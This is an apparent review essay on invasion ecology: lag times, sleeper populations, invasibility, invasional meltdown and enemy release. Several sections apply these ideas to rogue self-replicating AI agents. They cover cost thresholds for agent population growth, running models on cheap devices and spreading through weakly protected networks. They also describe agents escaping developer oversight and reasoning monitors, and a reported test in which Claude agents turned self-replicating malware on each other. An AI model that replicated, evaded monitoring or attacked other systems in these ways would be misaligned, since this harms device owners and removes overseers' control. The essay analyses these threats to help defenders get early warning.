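No method can make up for missing specimens. For Yorkshire fog, a pasture grass, on New Zealand's South Island, the new method gives a lag of 92 years if years without specimens are taken to mean that the grass was scarce, but no lag if they are taken to mean that nobody was looking. Collectors took no specimens of it for more than six decades, so the data cannot show which assumption is right. In Australia, the method finds a 52-year lag for the European sea rocket, a beach plant, but people collected it in three states along the south coast during those years, so it was already spreading fast.

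Herbarium records can also hide real delays. The first South African specimen of the grass serrated tussock dates from 1952, but farmers knew the plant before 1930.

The very long lags are the most doubtful. In both reanalysed sets, the longest lags belonged to the species with the earliest first records, which date from times when few people collected plants and the gaps between specimens were wide. The sycamore's 320-year lag is counted from a record of 1613 and probably has the same problem. Lags of a few decades are much better supported.

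### What causes a lag

*Lag times and exotic species* (Crooks, 2005) distinguishes the slow start of any exponential growth from prolonged lags, which end when something changes in the invader or its surroundings.

A population that grows exponentially at a constant rate seems to start slowly. Ten individuals that double every three years become 320 after 15 years, 1,280 after 21 and 5,120 after 27, and they pass 10,000 just before year 30. On a graph that goes up to 10,000, the first two decades look almost flat. Hyndman and colleagues do not call this a lag, because the growth rate doesn't change at the end of it. They have a point, since no event in year 20 is needed to explain the growth that follows.

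Poor detection adds to the illusion. Suppose nobody notices the species until there are 1,000 individuals, which takes about 20 years. The people who find it watch it increase tenfold in the next ten years and may well conclude that it has only just arrived. Surveys sensitive enough to detect 500 individuals would find the species only three years sooner, because halving the detection threshold gains just one doubling time.

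Biologists made this mistake with two species of diatom, a kind of microscopic alga, that suddenly bloomed in Canadian lakes. They took both for new arrivals in North America, but lake sediments later showed that the diatoms had been there for a long time (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021, *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations*).

In other cases, the environment does delay a population's growth. Many of the trees and shrubs Kowarik studied first spread in the second half of the nineteenth or twentieth century. He attributed this partly to warming after the Little Ice Age, which the heat of the growing city reinforced, and partly to the open ground left by wartime destruction.

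A plant can also find better conditions by moving. Robeck and colleagues compared the climates that 553 species occupied before and after their lags ended. The average climate had shifted significantly for 81% of them, and on average 44% of the later records lay outside the range of climates occupied during the lag. Any spreading plant will meet new climates, so they also compared early and late records of 1,849 species without lags, and found smaller shifts. This suggests that many plants started in mediocre places and began spreading rapidly once they reached better ones, though they could not rule out that patchy collecting produced some of the pattern.

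There is weaker evidence that delays occur because species must first adapt genetically. Brändle and Brandl found that species with extra sets of chromosomes escaped from gardens sooner, which is expected if spare copies of genes speed up adaptation. But such plants often already tolerate a wider range of conditions, which could also explain their earlier escape. Trees also escaped no later than shrubs, although their longer generations should have slowed their evolution. Delays can also come from an Allee effect, which can keep a population small until more founders arrive.

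### The spiny water flea in Lake Mendota

Spear and colleagues use the term sleeper population for an established population that stays scarce and does no noticeable harm until a change in its environment triggers rapid growth. Their main example is the spiny water flea, a small predatory crustacean. In September 2009, University of Wisconsin–Madison students netted hundreds of them in Lake Mendota on a class trip. Nobody had reported the species there before, although researchers had sampled the lake's plankton every two weeks outside winter since 1976. That autumn its density reached 300 animals per cubic metre.

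Walsh, Munoz and Vander Zanden (2016), in *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly*, investigated when an invasive water flea had arrived in one of the world's best-studied lakes. They checked old samples that the monitoring programme had stored without counting and found two of the water fleas from before 2009. They also drilled a core from the lake bed, where the animals' tail spines keep well, and found spines in layers going back to 1994, give or take five years. The species had lived in the lake for at least a decade, and as many as 200 rounds of sampling had missed it.

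Water fleas do best at temperatures up to about 25°C. The surface of Lake Mendota usually gets warmer than that in midsummer, and the deep water runs out of oxygen, so they cannot retreat downwards. July 2009 was the coolest July since at least 1895. Walsh and colleagues built a population model in which hatching, growth and death depend on temperature. In the model, the water fleas stayed rare for years and then increased rapidly in 2009. They left so many resting eggs in the mud that their numbers remained high after the warm summers returned.

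The spines and stored samples are strong evidence that the water flea had been there all along. The evidence that the cool summer triggered the outbreak is good but weaker, because it comes from a single case and from a model that uses measurements taken after the outbreak began. The model also predicts more animals in early summer than the nets caught.

### Invasion debt

If many species lag, the invaders present today are partly the result of trade decades ago, and some effects of current trade have yet to appear. Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2011), in *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt*, looked for this delay in ten groups of organisms, from fungi to mammals, across 28 European countries. The number of established foreign species in a country matched its economic activity in 1900 better than in 2000. Recent activity mattered more for birds and insects, which disperse easily.

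Part of this pattern would appear even without lags, because established species accumulate and a country that already traded heavily in 1900 has had longer to collect them. Kowarik's dates are more direct evidence of lags. Germans grow about 3,150 foreign woody species, of which only 210 had begun to spread around Berlin. He wrote that it might be only a matter of time before the foxglove tree, then wild only in especially warm parts of Germany, spread there too. According to a footnote, one had turned up by a house wall in Berlin's Friedrichstrasse on 7 October 1995.

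The delay can also shrink. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* assumes that a plant has some chance of escaping each year and predicts that more gardening will shorten the average delay. The planting and escape dates it examines support this prediction. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025) found, from more than 130 years of New Zealand nursery catalogues, that ornamental plants that invade natural areas had shorter delays than other ornamentals that went wild, so the worst invaders do not necessarily take longest.

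### Growth lags and detection lags in AI agents

OpenAI took 68 days to understand its agents' message board. This was a lag in detection, since the agents were neither scarce nor dormant. During a lag in growth, a few agents would keep themselves going somewhere without increasing much. No one has confirmed such a population on the open internet. There may be none, or there may be a small one that nobody has found. A small population can go undetected for a long time, as happened in Lake Mendota.

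*The Next Ecology*, an online essay written after the Hugging Face incident, argues that cost is the main constraint on self-copying models. It estimates that running one of the most advanced models takes about a million dollars' worth of computing hardware. It considers the best open-weight models already capable enough to be a threat, so growth could begin once they become affordable to run.

A simple calculation shows how abruptly that could happen. Suppose each agent earns $500 a month, the population spends all its income on next month's hardware, and defenders shut down a fifth of the agents each month before they are paid. Out of 100 agents, the remaining 80 then earn $40,000. If running an agent costs $1,000 a month, that pays for only 40 agents, and the population soon dies out. At $400 it pays for 100, and the population holds steady. At $300 it pays for 133, and the population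 doubles in under two and a half months. The population therefore grows only once the cost falls below $400, and a further drop of just $100 is enough for rapid growth.

However, the water fleas survived the warm summers, whereas agents that cannot cover their costs disappear. Until hardware got cheap enough, agents would repeatedly fail rather than persist as a sleeper population. The model itself would survive on the disks of everyone who had downloaded it. Open-weight models are therefore closer to Kowarik's garden trees, which people kept alive for generations before conditions let them escape. Cheaper hardware would end a delay before establishment rather than after it.

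The argument about cost also works better for large models than for small ones. Even for large models, a million dollars overstates the cost per agent, since one cluster can serve many agents at once. Somebody still has to obtain the first cluster, though. Lack of capability held back the small models that Zhou and Freeman ran on cheap household devices. Agents that break into other people's machines don't pay for hardware, so falling prices would help them mainly by putting more powerful machines in homes and offices.

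Growth could begin because either hardware or small models improve. The essay's prediction of self-replicating models by the end of 2027 relies on an answer from FutureSearch, an online forecasting tool, which is weak support for a date.

Zhou and Freeman estimated that a population on household devices might double in days. If the ten individuals from the earlier example doubled every three days instead of every three years, they would reach 10,000 in a month. Defenders who noticed them at 1,000 would have ten days before the population reached 10,000, and a detection system twice as sensitive would add three days. At that rate, ten agents could in theory grow to more than 60 million in the 68 days that OpenAI needed, but they would run out of machines long before that.

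Fast doubling does not shorten the wait for cheaper chips or better small models, which could still take months or years. A long quiet period might therefore end with only a few weeks' notice. Crooks advises assuming that any introduced species could do harm, even if it has been harmless for a long time, and this advice applies even more strongly to agents. Counting rogue agents would give a very late warning. Researchers could get an earlier warning by tracking the smallest model that can complete the whole copying cycle and the cheapest machine that can run it. They could track both before any rogue population exists.

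## What makes a place easy to invade, and when invaders help each other

One cool summer probably let the spiny water flea take over Lake Mendota. An invader's success depends on the state of the place it reaches, and ecologists have long argued about which places are easiest to invade. Elton thought they were places with few species. Later work suggests that the amount of unused light, water and nutrients matters more directly, and that one invader sometimes helps another establish itself.

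### Diversity and resistance

Elton noticed that islands, which have fewer species than continents, seemed to suffer more from introduced species. He also noticed that pest outbreaks were common in fields of a single crop and rare in tropical forests. Both observations have other explanations, since settlers brought many species to islands and farmers plough their fields. Testing his claim properly meant varying the number of species while keeping everything else the same.

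*Biodiversity as a barrier to ecological invasion* (Kennedy, Naeem and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment on 147 grassland plots in Minnesota, each three metres square. The plots contained between 1 and 24 species, drawn at random from a pool of 24. After three years of weeding out everything else, the team stopped weeding a small area in each plot and let seeds blow in from the weedy fields nearby. Over the next two summers they mapped about 53,000 plants, some 13,000 of which were foreign invaders. Invaders covered 91% less ground in the 24-species plots than in the single-species plots in the first year, and 96% less in the second.

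Crowding seems to have been the cause. Diverse plots had more plants packed around any given point, and invaders mostly came up where they had fewer close neighbours than a randomly chosen point. A plot with many species is also more likely to include an unusually strong competitor, which could account for most of the resistance to invaders by itself. Kennedy and colleagues could not fully separate this effect from that of diversity. But the most diverse plots had all started with the same 24 species, and crowding still helped predict which of those plots the invaders would cover.

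Surveys of natural vegetation often find that places with more native plant species also have more foreign ones, as Thomas Stohlgren and colleagues reported from the Colorado Rockies in 1999. Jonathan Levine found the same pattern along a Californian river, where plants grow on clumps of sedge. But when he varied the number of native species himself and added foreign seeds, the foreign plants did worse in the more diverse clumps. In the natural clumps, differences in how many seeds arrived had hidden this effect.

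A made-up example shows how the two patterns can coexist. Suppose that on a dry hillside, one-metre plots with 4 native species have 3 foreign ones, and plots with 8 native species have only 1. In a nearby river valley, plots with 12 native species have 7 foreign ones, and plots with 16 have 5. Within each habitat, plots with more native species have fewer foreign ones. But the valley plots have more of both than the hillside plots, because the valley has better soil and floods keep bringing seeds.

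Jason Fridley and colleagues reviewed this "invasion paradox" in 2007. They found that negative relationships were typical of small areas, especially in experiments, and positive ones of large areas. They identified eight processes that could produce one pattern or the other, but none that could produce both, and doubted that any simple general theory would cover them all. They concluded that regions rich in native species will probably attract many foreign ones, and that losing native species locally can make invasion worse. The small-scale pattern has exceptions, since Stohlgren's positive relationship in the Rockies held even in plots of one square metre.

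Resistance also tends to be partial. Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, pooled earlier experiments and found that competing plants and plant-eating animals reduced the success of individual invaders by similar amounts. They found little evidence that either could repel an invasion completely. More often, resident species limited the abundance of invaders that had already established.

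Propagule pressure can explain this. Suppose resident plants cut a seed's chance of establishing from 1% to 0.1%. If 100 seeds arrive, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63% to about 10%. If 5,000 arrive, that chance is over 99% even with the residents.

### Disturbance and unused resources

If crowding keeps invaders out, reducing it should make invasion easier. Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000) built a general theory on this idea in *Fluctuating resources in plant communities*. In their theory, a plant community becomes easier to invade whenever its unused resources increase, which can happen in two ways.

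If a meadow receives 100 units of water and its plants take up 95, a newcomer has 5 units to live on. If cattle graze the meadow and the surviving plants take up only 70, the newcomer has 30. A wet spring that raises the supply to 125 has the same effect, as long as the residents still take up 95. This surplus disappears when the residents regrow or the rain stops. An invasion therefore needs seeds to arrive during a surplus, and Davis and colleagues think this coincidence explains why invasions are so hard to predict. A disturbed field with no foreign seeds nearby may grow back, while an identical field beside a weedy road fills with invaders.

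The theory also helps explain the conflicting results on diversity. A diverse meadow will resist invasion if its plants use resources more completely, as they seem to have done in Minnesota, but a fire or flood can still leave it with plenty of unused resources. Davis and colleagues therefore predicted no fixed relationship between the number of species in a place and how easy it is to invade.

In 2001 Davis and Melissa Pelsor tested the theory by adding foreign species to plots of grasses and other small plants and varying the water supply and the amount of competition. A rise in available resources lasting as little as a week could greatly improve the invaders' survival and cover. The difference was still visible up to a year later, but someone who inspected the plots only at the end could not have known what caused it.

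A larger experiment combined this theory with Elton's. *Nutrient fluctuation has different effects on a tropical invader* describes 315 artificial plant communities and one invader, the tropical shrub *Chromolaena odorata*. Fluctuating nutrients affected the invader less in communities with more species, which suggests that diverse communities use up a sudden surplus before a newcomer can take much of it. The effect also depended on whether the resident plants were native or foreign, and the theory worked best for communities of a few foreign species.

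Spare resources should help any newcomer, including native plants not yet growing there, so they don't by themselves explain why foreign species so often do better than native ones on disturbed ground. *The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility, but not exotic advantage following disturbance* found that the theory accounts for how easily a place is invaded but not for this advantage.

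### The ants, scale insects and snails of Christmas Island

Invaders can themselves disturb a place. In 1999 Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle coined the term "invasional meltdown" for a process in which introduced species help each other survive and spread, so that the damage builds up. Ecologists call this help facilitation. Before 1999, they had paid much more attention to competition, which would make each successive invasion harder.

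The best-known case is Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. Tens of millions of red land crabs live in its rainforest and eat seedlings, fallen leaves and almost any snail they can catch. The yellow crazy ant arrived by accident between 1915 and 1934 and attracted little attention for decades. In 1989 scientists found the first supercolony, a dense network of nests whose ants do not fight each other. By 2002 supercolonies covered about a quarter of the forest.

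The ants have killed at least ten million crabs by spraying them with formic acid. The ants could not have become so numerous without scale insects, small introduced insects that suck sap from trees and excrete the surplus sugar as honeydew. The ants eat the honeydew and protect the scale insects. When researchers poisoned the ants in patches of forest, the scale insects there almost disappeared within a year. So the relationship between the ants and the scale insects is a true feedback, in which each species increases the other.

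The giant African land snail benefited next. It had been on the island for decades, but the crabs had kept it out of intact forest. The ants killed the crabs but left the snails alone. Peter Green and colleagues tracked the snail's spread across 750 sites for seven years and reported in 2011 that it was about 250 times more likely to invade a site inside an ant supercolony than one in intact forest. Where managers had suppressed the ants, the crabs came back and snails rarely invaded, which is good evidence that losing the crabs let the snails in.

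The snails are not known to help the ants in return. The case also doesn't fit Elton's theory well. The forest resisted snails mainly because of one very abundant crab species, so the number of species in the forest would not have shown how easily that resistance could collapse.

In December 2016, managers tried to cut off the ants' food supply by releasing a tiny Malaysian wasp that lays its eggs in the scale insects.

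### How often invaders help each other

Some evidence suggests that similar things happen elsewhere. *Opposing Effects of Native and Exotic Herbivores on Plant Invasions* (Parker, Burkepile and Hay, 2006) pooled 63 field experiments covering more than 100 foreign plant species. Native plant-eaters suppressed the foreign plants, whereas foreign plant-eaters increased both the abundance of foreign plants and the number of foreign species. By replacing native grazers with cattle, sheep and goats over much of the world, people have probably helped many foreign plants to spread.

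Foreign plants, however, usually don't help each other. In 2015, Sara Kuebbing and Martin Nuñez reviewed 65 studies of how foreign plants affect each other and found that most interactions were harmful or made no difference. Helpful interactions were about three times as common when the neighbour was a plant that adds nitrogen to the soil. In several studies, removing the dominant foreign plant mainly benefited other foreign plants it had been suppressing.

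When Simberloff returned to the subject in 2006, he thought that cases of one introduced species helping another were well documented, but that nobody had conclusively shown a full meltdown, in which the number of introduced species and their impact both accelerate. The Christmas Island snail study later strengthened the case for meltdown, but it traced only one additional invader on one island. Invaders seem most likely to help each other when one feeds another or kills its enemies, and most likely to compete when they need the same things.

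### Computing power as the unused resource

An AI agent needs computing power to run. The world has a lot of idle computing power, but most of it is useless to a rogue AI population because the machines are too weak or too well protected. Zhou and Freeman's study for Anthropic examined both limits on some of the least promising hardware available.

They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 apiece. According to Wright, the linked boxes could run Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, without help from any data centre. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports a speed of only 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the model wrote around 18 words a minute. At that speed, a task needing 100,000 tokens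 of reasoning would take three days.

Smaller models run faster and fit on a single device, but they are less dependable. Saxton tried a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls his house, giving it three rules and a list of three devices it could operate. It followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's test proves little, but it illustrates the trade-off between fitting on poor hardware and being able to carry out a long plan.

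Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately. In one experiment, GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices on a simulated Android network in four out of five trials. Zhou and Freeman describe this success rate as an upper bound because the devices had no login protection. Another experiment used two networks of eight machines, joined by a gateway that was harder to get through. The researchers handled the break-ins and got the model running, so the agents only had to find their way from one network to the other.

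GLM-5.2 has hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many for 15 television boxes with 60 gigabytes of memory between them. The study showed that a fairly capable model can run on cheap devices and that a much larger one can spread between poorly protected devices, but it did not show one model doing both. Marco Figueroa, who runs Mozilla's programme of rewards for reporting security flaws, accused Anthropic of "fear mongering driven marketing". The objection applies better to some of the headlines than to the study, since Zhou and Freeman stated the shortcuts themselves.

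Size is another obstacle. Experts told Live Science in May that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. This is a good argument about the largest models, but Saxton's model was a 768-megabyte file, and at the same compression a 26-billion-parameter model would take up about 20 gigabytes. Few households monitor their network traffic, also.

The theory of fluctuating resources suggests when such devices might become easier to invade. The supply of computing power is rising because, as Zhou and Freeman note, more household devices now come with chips designed to run AI models. A newly discovered security flaw is like a disturbance, since it makes many machines available until their owners install a fix. Fixes for off-brand devices often come late or never, so these devices can stay vulnerable for years. Agents would still have to be around to exploit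 the flaw. A population already running somewhere could exploit each new flaw as it appeared, much as roadside weeds spread seeds to every newly ploughed field beside the road.

### Uniform software

A software flaw exposes more computers to attack when more of them run that software. *CyberInsecurity*, a September 2003 report by Dan Geer and six other security specialists, made this argument about Microsoft. Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers, and that August the Blaster worm had infected hundreds of thousands of them through a single flaw. The report compared Windows to a crop monoculture, in which one disease can destroy a whole harvest. A trade association that included several of Microsoft's rivals published the report. Geer's employer, a security company with Microsoft as a client, fired him almost immediately.

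Running a variety of programs can make a total loss much less likely without reducing the average loss. Suppose a million machines all run the same program, and each year there is a 10% chance that an attacker finds a serious flaw in it. On average, attackers compromise 100,000 machines a year. If the machines are instead split equally between ten unrelated programs, each with the same 10% chance of a flaw, the average loss is still 100,000 machines. But the chance of losing the whole million in one year drops from one in ten to one in ten billion, while the chance of losing at least some machines rises from 10% to 65%.

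Variety in software therefore makes small invasions more common and enormous ones much rarer. This tradeoff is worthwhile if agents have a critical population size, as Crawley and Tanaka suggest, because a single flaw in uniform software could let a small group quickly grow past it. The tradeoff is less worthwhile for a company that keeps the same data on ten different systems, because an attacker needs to get into only one.

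The calculation assumes that an attacker who gets into one kind of machine is no better at getting into the others. That was reasonable for Blaster, which could not infect a Macintosh, but it is much less reasonable for an agent like the Toronto and Cambridge worm, which adapted to each target. If an agent could break into eight of the ten programs, 800,000 machines would be exposed. Zhou and Freeman's finding that a small model could run on eight of nine types of hardware also suggests that variety offers limited protection, although it concerned running on a device rather than breaking into it. Varied software probably still slows agents down, since each new target takes time and computing power, but it is unlikely to stop capable ones.

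### Would different agents help each other or compete?

A television box with 4 gigabytes of memory has little room for a second agent, so groups of agents competing for the same boxes would have good reason to remove each other. Ordinary malware already does this. The Welchia worm of 2003 entered computers through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Mirai, which took over large numbers of cameras and home routers in 2016, removed rival programs from the devices it infected.

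Whether AI agents cooperate probably depends more on whether their tasks conflict than on whether they are copies of the same model. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines. Each had to translate a shared program into a different programming language, so they could not all succeed, and they used self-replicating malware against one another. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, which were working on similar problems and could use each other's results, recruited one another instead.

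Commenters on *personality self replicators*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, disagree about what a world with many replicating agents would look like. One expects the first successful family to make modified copies of itself and occupy every neighbouring niche before competitors do. Another expects that people will be happy to trade with most self-replicating agents. Neither has any data on such populations. The first prediction assumes that modified copies will stay on good terms with the originals, and the Claude experiment gives some reason to doubt this.

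Agents could also help each other without cooperating. The crazy ants helped the snails unintentionally, and an agent that switched off a machine's security software would make things easier for whatever arrived next. The criminals behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that police disrupted in 2021, made a business of this by selling access to other gangs, some of which installed ransomware. Rogue agents that needed money could do the same.

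If two groups of agents are competing for the same devices, deleting the stronger group frees computing power for the weaker one, just as clearing a dominant foreign plant often benefits the foreign plants around it. Defenders would have to fix the flaw that let the stronger group in, or replace the devices, before the weaker group took them over.

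## Escape from natural enemies

An introduced species usually leaves behind most of the predators, parasites and diseases that attacked it at home. According to the enemy release hypothesis, this is why some species become far more abundant abroad than at home. Ecologists have shown clearly that introduced species lose enemies, but they have had much less success showing that this loss causes invasions.

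### The missing parasites

As early as 1915, the Swiss botanist Albert Thellung suggested that newly arrived plants often spread because certain enemies are missing (Heger, Jeschke and colleagues 2024, *Hypothesis Description*). The version most ecologists test comes from a 2002 article by Ryan Keane and Michael Crawley. It claims that enemies limit an introduced species at home, that fewer of them attack it abroad, and that its population grows more as a result.

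There is strong evidence that species face fewer enemies abroad than at home. In 2003 Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared disease records for 473 European plant species that had gone wild in the United States. On average, 84% fewer fungal species and 24% fewer viral species infected each plant there than in Europe. Torchin and Mitchell (2004) describe a similar pattern that Torchin's team had found in 26 animal species, from snails to mammals. On average, each species had 16 kinds of parasite at home and brought only three of them abroad. Each also picked up about a quarter as many new kinds as it had lost, so it still had fewer than half the original number.

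An introduced species can lose its parasites in several ways. A small group of founders may include no infected animals. Some parasites need a second host that doesn't live in the new region. Others can persist only where hosts are crowded, so they may disappear while the founding population is still small.

Some of the difference is an artefact. Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues point out in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?* (2004) that researchers study most species more closely in their native range. Of 26 randomly chosen studies on parasites of rats, mosquitofish and rabbits, only five looked at introduced populations. And if an introduced plant population grew from seeds from a single valley, counting every disease the species has anywhere in Europe exaggerates what it lost. Both 2003 surveys partly adjusted for the size of the regions they compared, and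 the gap is probably too large for such biases to explain most of it.

### Why fewer enemies need not mean faster growth

Torchin and Mitchell write the benefit of losing parasites as a difference between two sums:

R = Σ(M_n × V_n) − Σ(M_i × V_i)

The first sum covers every parasite species in the native range (n), and the second covers every one in the introduced range (i). M is the average abundance of a parasite, V is how much harm it does, and R is the resulting release.

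Suppose a crab in its native range has nine mild parasites that each reduce its growth by 1 unit, and a severe one that reduces it by 30. If it leaves the nine mild ones behind, it escapes 90% of its parasite species but only 23% of the harm, whereas leaving just the severe one behind would spare it 10% of the species and 77% of the harm. Most surveys count only species, so they don't measure how much harm the crab has escaped. In 2004 Torchin and Mitchell knew of no study that had measured every term in the equation.

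Losing natural enemies does not always help a species. Marram grass, a European dune plant, has a third fewer species of harmful root fungus in California than in the Netherlands, and 90% fewer species of root-attacking worm. But experiments with sterilised soil found no resulting gain in germination, survival or growth, possibly because the grass already resisted those enemies well. Colautti and colleagues expect a species to benefit at once from losing an enemy that was limiting it, but to benefit from losing one it already resisted only if it can redirect resources from defence to growth.

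The best test is to remove enemies in both the native and invaded regions and see where the species benefits. Few studies have done this, according to *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores* (2019). In one that did, Saara DeWalt and colleagues protected a tropical shrub called soapbush from fungi and insects in Costa Rica, where it is native, and in Hawaii, where it is invasive. Protection improved its growth and survival only in the shade of Costa Rican forests. This fits where soapbush grows. It is limited to open ground in Costa Rica but also invades forest in Hawaii. Similarly, rodents reduced seedlings of cheatgrass, a Eurasian grass that has invaded the deserts of the American West, by nearly 60% in its native region but had no such effect in the invaded region, according to the review *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* (2026).

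These experiments support all three of Keane and Crawley's claims for particular species in particular habitats. But enemy release alone can't explain in general why a few introduced species become invasive, because nearly all introduced species lose enemies, including the many that never spread. In 2004 Colautti and colleagues found no tests of enemy release in harmless introduced species. In *No release for the wicked* (2015), Schultheis, Berardi and Lau used three years of data on 61 plant species and found that release changed over time and was not linked to invasiveness.

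### Comparing invaders with their relatives or their neighbours

Colautti and colleagues reviewed 25 tests of the enemy release hypothesis and found that the results depended heavily on what was compared. Twelve studies compared the same species in its native and introduced ranges. Ten of these supported the hypothesis, one was mixed and one found no support. The other 13 compared introduced and native species living in the same place. Only four of these found that enemies affected the introduced species less, while four found that enemies affected them more.

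A plant can suffer less insect damage abroad than at home and still have no advantage over its new neighbours. If insects eat 20% of its leaves at home and 5% abroad, it has escaped most of the damage, but this gives it no advantage over native plants that also lose 5%. Comparing an invader with its neighbours is therefore more useful for explaining why it displaces native plants, while comparing it with plants of the same species at home is more useful for explaining why it grows better than it used to.

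Later studies have mostly found the same split. *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis* (Meijer, Schilthuizen and colleagues, 2016) combined data on more than 700 plant species. Fewer kinds of insect lived on foreign plants than on native plants in the same place, but the amount of leaf damage did not differ significantly. Many plant-eating insects specialise in one kind of plant and so are missing from foreign plants, but a few unspecialised insects can eat just as much.

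Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, estimated leaf damage on 16 plant species and found about 6.5 times as much in their native ranges as in Australia, where people had introduced them. Galmán, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory*, used data on 504 species from six continents. Animals had eaten an average of 5% of native plants, 5% of invasive plants and 6% of foreign plants that were not invasive. Galmán and colleagues also found no difference between native and introduced ranges for ten species surveyed in both, which is hard to reconcile with the Australian result. Australia's isolation may have kept out more of the plants' old enemies, and ten species is a small sample.

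Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, judge that more of the published evidence contradicts enemy release than supports it. Brian and Catford (2023), in *A mechanistic framework of enemy release*, think much of the disagreement arises because studies test different things under different conditions. They treat the benefit of losing enemies as the product of three factors: how much harm the enemies do, how diverse they are and how the host adapts. Losing dozens of harmless enemies therefore makes little difference, because the first factor is close to zero. Enemy release occurs in some species, but it is a poor predictor of which newcomers will spread.

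### Importing enemies on purpose

Biological control is the deliberate import of a natural enemy to reduce a pest. It can test whether enemies suppress an invader across an entire country, which small-plot experiments cannot do.

By 1925 prickly pear, a cactus that settlers had planted in hedges and gardens, covered about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. That year scientists imported eggs of *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentine moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the cactus. They bred the moth in huge numbers and began releasing it in 1926. By the early 1930s most of the dense stands had collapsed, and prickly pear has never spread as widely since.

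Australian scientists released myxoma virus against European rabbits in 1950. The virus causes only mild disease in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but at first it killed more than 99% of the European rabbits it infected. Within a few years the most common strains were killing about 70% to 95%.

The virus weakened because mosquitoes carry it from sores on living rabbits. If mosquitoes pass the virus from a sick rabbit to a new one every five days, a strain that kills in ten days infects about two more rabbits, while one that takes 20 days infects about four. The slower strain therefore becomes more common. The rabbits also evolved resistance. In one area, a strain that had killed 90% of rabbits killed about a quarter of those born after seven epidemics.

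Both cases show that an enemy can keep an invader's numbers down, but neither quite tests enemy release. The main prickly pear species came from around the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, far from the moth's native range, and European rabbits had never encountered myxoma virus, so escape from those particular enemies cannot explain why either invader spread.

A closer test comes from the cottony cushion scale, an Australian insect that was ruining California's citrus groves in the 1880s. An imported Australian ladybird brought it under control within about two years. When growers sprayed DDT in the 1940s, they killed the ladybirds, and the scale insects surged again.

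Most attempts at biological control are less successful. According to Colautti and colleagues, about 40% to 80% of the agents fail to control their target. In 2016 Matthew Cock and colleagues counted about 6,000 introductions of insects against insect pests. About a third led to establishment, and only about a tenth gave satisfactory control. A failure is weak evidence about enemy release if the imported enemy never established itself. The successes may also lead researchers to overestimate how much enemies mattered in the target's native range, since an imported enemy has often escaped its own parasites.

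Control agents can also harm other species. People released the cactus moth on Caribbean islands, and in 1989 it reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti, including the rare semaphore cactus. The prickly pear it destroyed in Australia is native to Florida.

Natural enemies used to control a pest do not always stay where people put them. In 1952 a French doctor released myxoma virus on his walled estate, and within a few years it had killed most of the wild rabbits in much of western Europe. In 1995 a second rabbit virus escaped from a quarantined trial on an island off South Australia and spread across the mainland before officials had approved its release.

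### New enemies accumulate

Invaders gradually pick up new enemies. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010), in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*, studied 124 European plants in North America. Those introduced 400 years ago had six times as many kinds of fungus and virus as those introduced 40 years ago. Torchin and Mitchell found the same tendency in the European green crab. Across five introduced populations, time since arrival accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of parasite species.

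Some of these enemies arrive from the invader's native range with later shipments, and others are local species that begin to attack the invader. Ecologists suspect that they cause some later collapses of invasive populations. However, Xirocostas and colleagues found no clear link between how long ago a plant arrived and how much damage it had escaped, though they studied only 16 species, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

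New enemies can even help an invader if they hurt its neighbours more. Dickie and colleagues describe a model in which a native plant and an invasive plant do not compete but share an enemy. The native and the enemy coexist until the invader arrives. The enemy then multiplies on the invader, which regrows quickly, and the slower-growing native declines sharply. The model shows only that this can happen, but in some experiments enemies did reduce native plants more than invasive ones.

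### The enemies of AI agents

For AI agents, an enemy is anything that shuts them down or takes away the computers, accounts or money they need. The most specialised enemy is their developer, which can read the agents' written reasoning, search their logs and switch off their machines. Agents running their own copy of the weights elsewhere would escape this oversight, but agents using a stolen account on the developer's own service would not, because the developer could close the account. Agents running on an open-weight model have much less to escape, since nobody oversees every copy.

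A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that tendency when its weights are copied elsewhere, unless someone removes it with further training. Similarly, a few parasites travel with their hosts to a new range.

Outside the developer's systems, agents would meet several enemies for the first time, including security software on other people's machines, cloud and payment companies that close suspicious accounts, and police who can seize servers. Agents may already compete with other agents inside the developer's systems, but on the internet they would also compete with criminals' malware for machines. Most of these enemies are generalists, which don't target AI agents specifically. For example, banks designed their identity checks to catch human fraudsters, but the checks also hindered the models in RepliBench.

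Whether escape lets a population grow depends on its total losses. Suppose a population of agents grows by 10% a week before losses, and their developer's controls would remove 30% a week. The agents escape those controls, but security software now removes 4% a week, account closures 5% and rivals 3%. Total losses are 12% a week instead of 30%, but the population still shrinks by 2% a week.

In the Hugging Face incident, Hugging Face was a more effective enemy than the agents' own developer, OpenAI. OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running, so the agents had little to escape from there, and Hugging Face cut them off. A population on household devices that nobody watches would come much closer to enemy release, because it would leave its developer's oversight behind and meet few new enemies.

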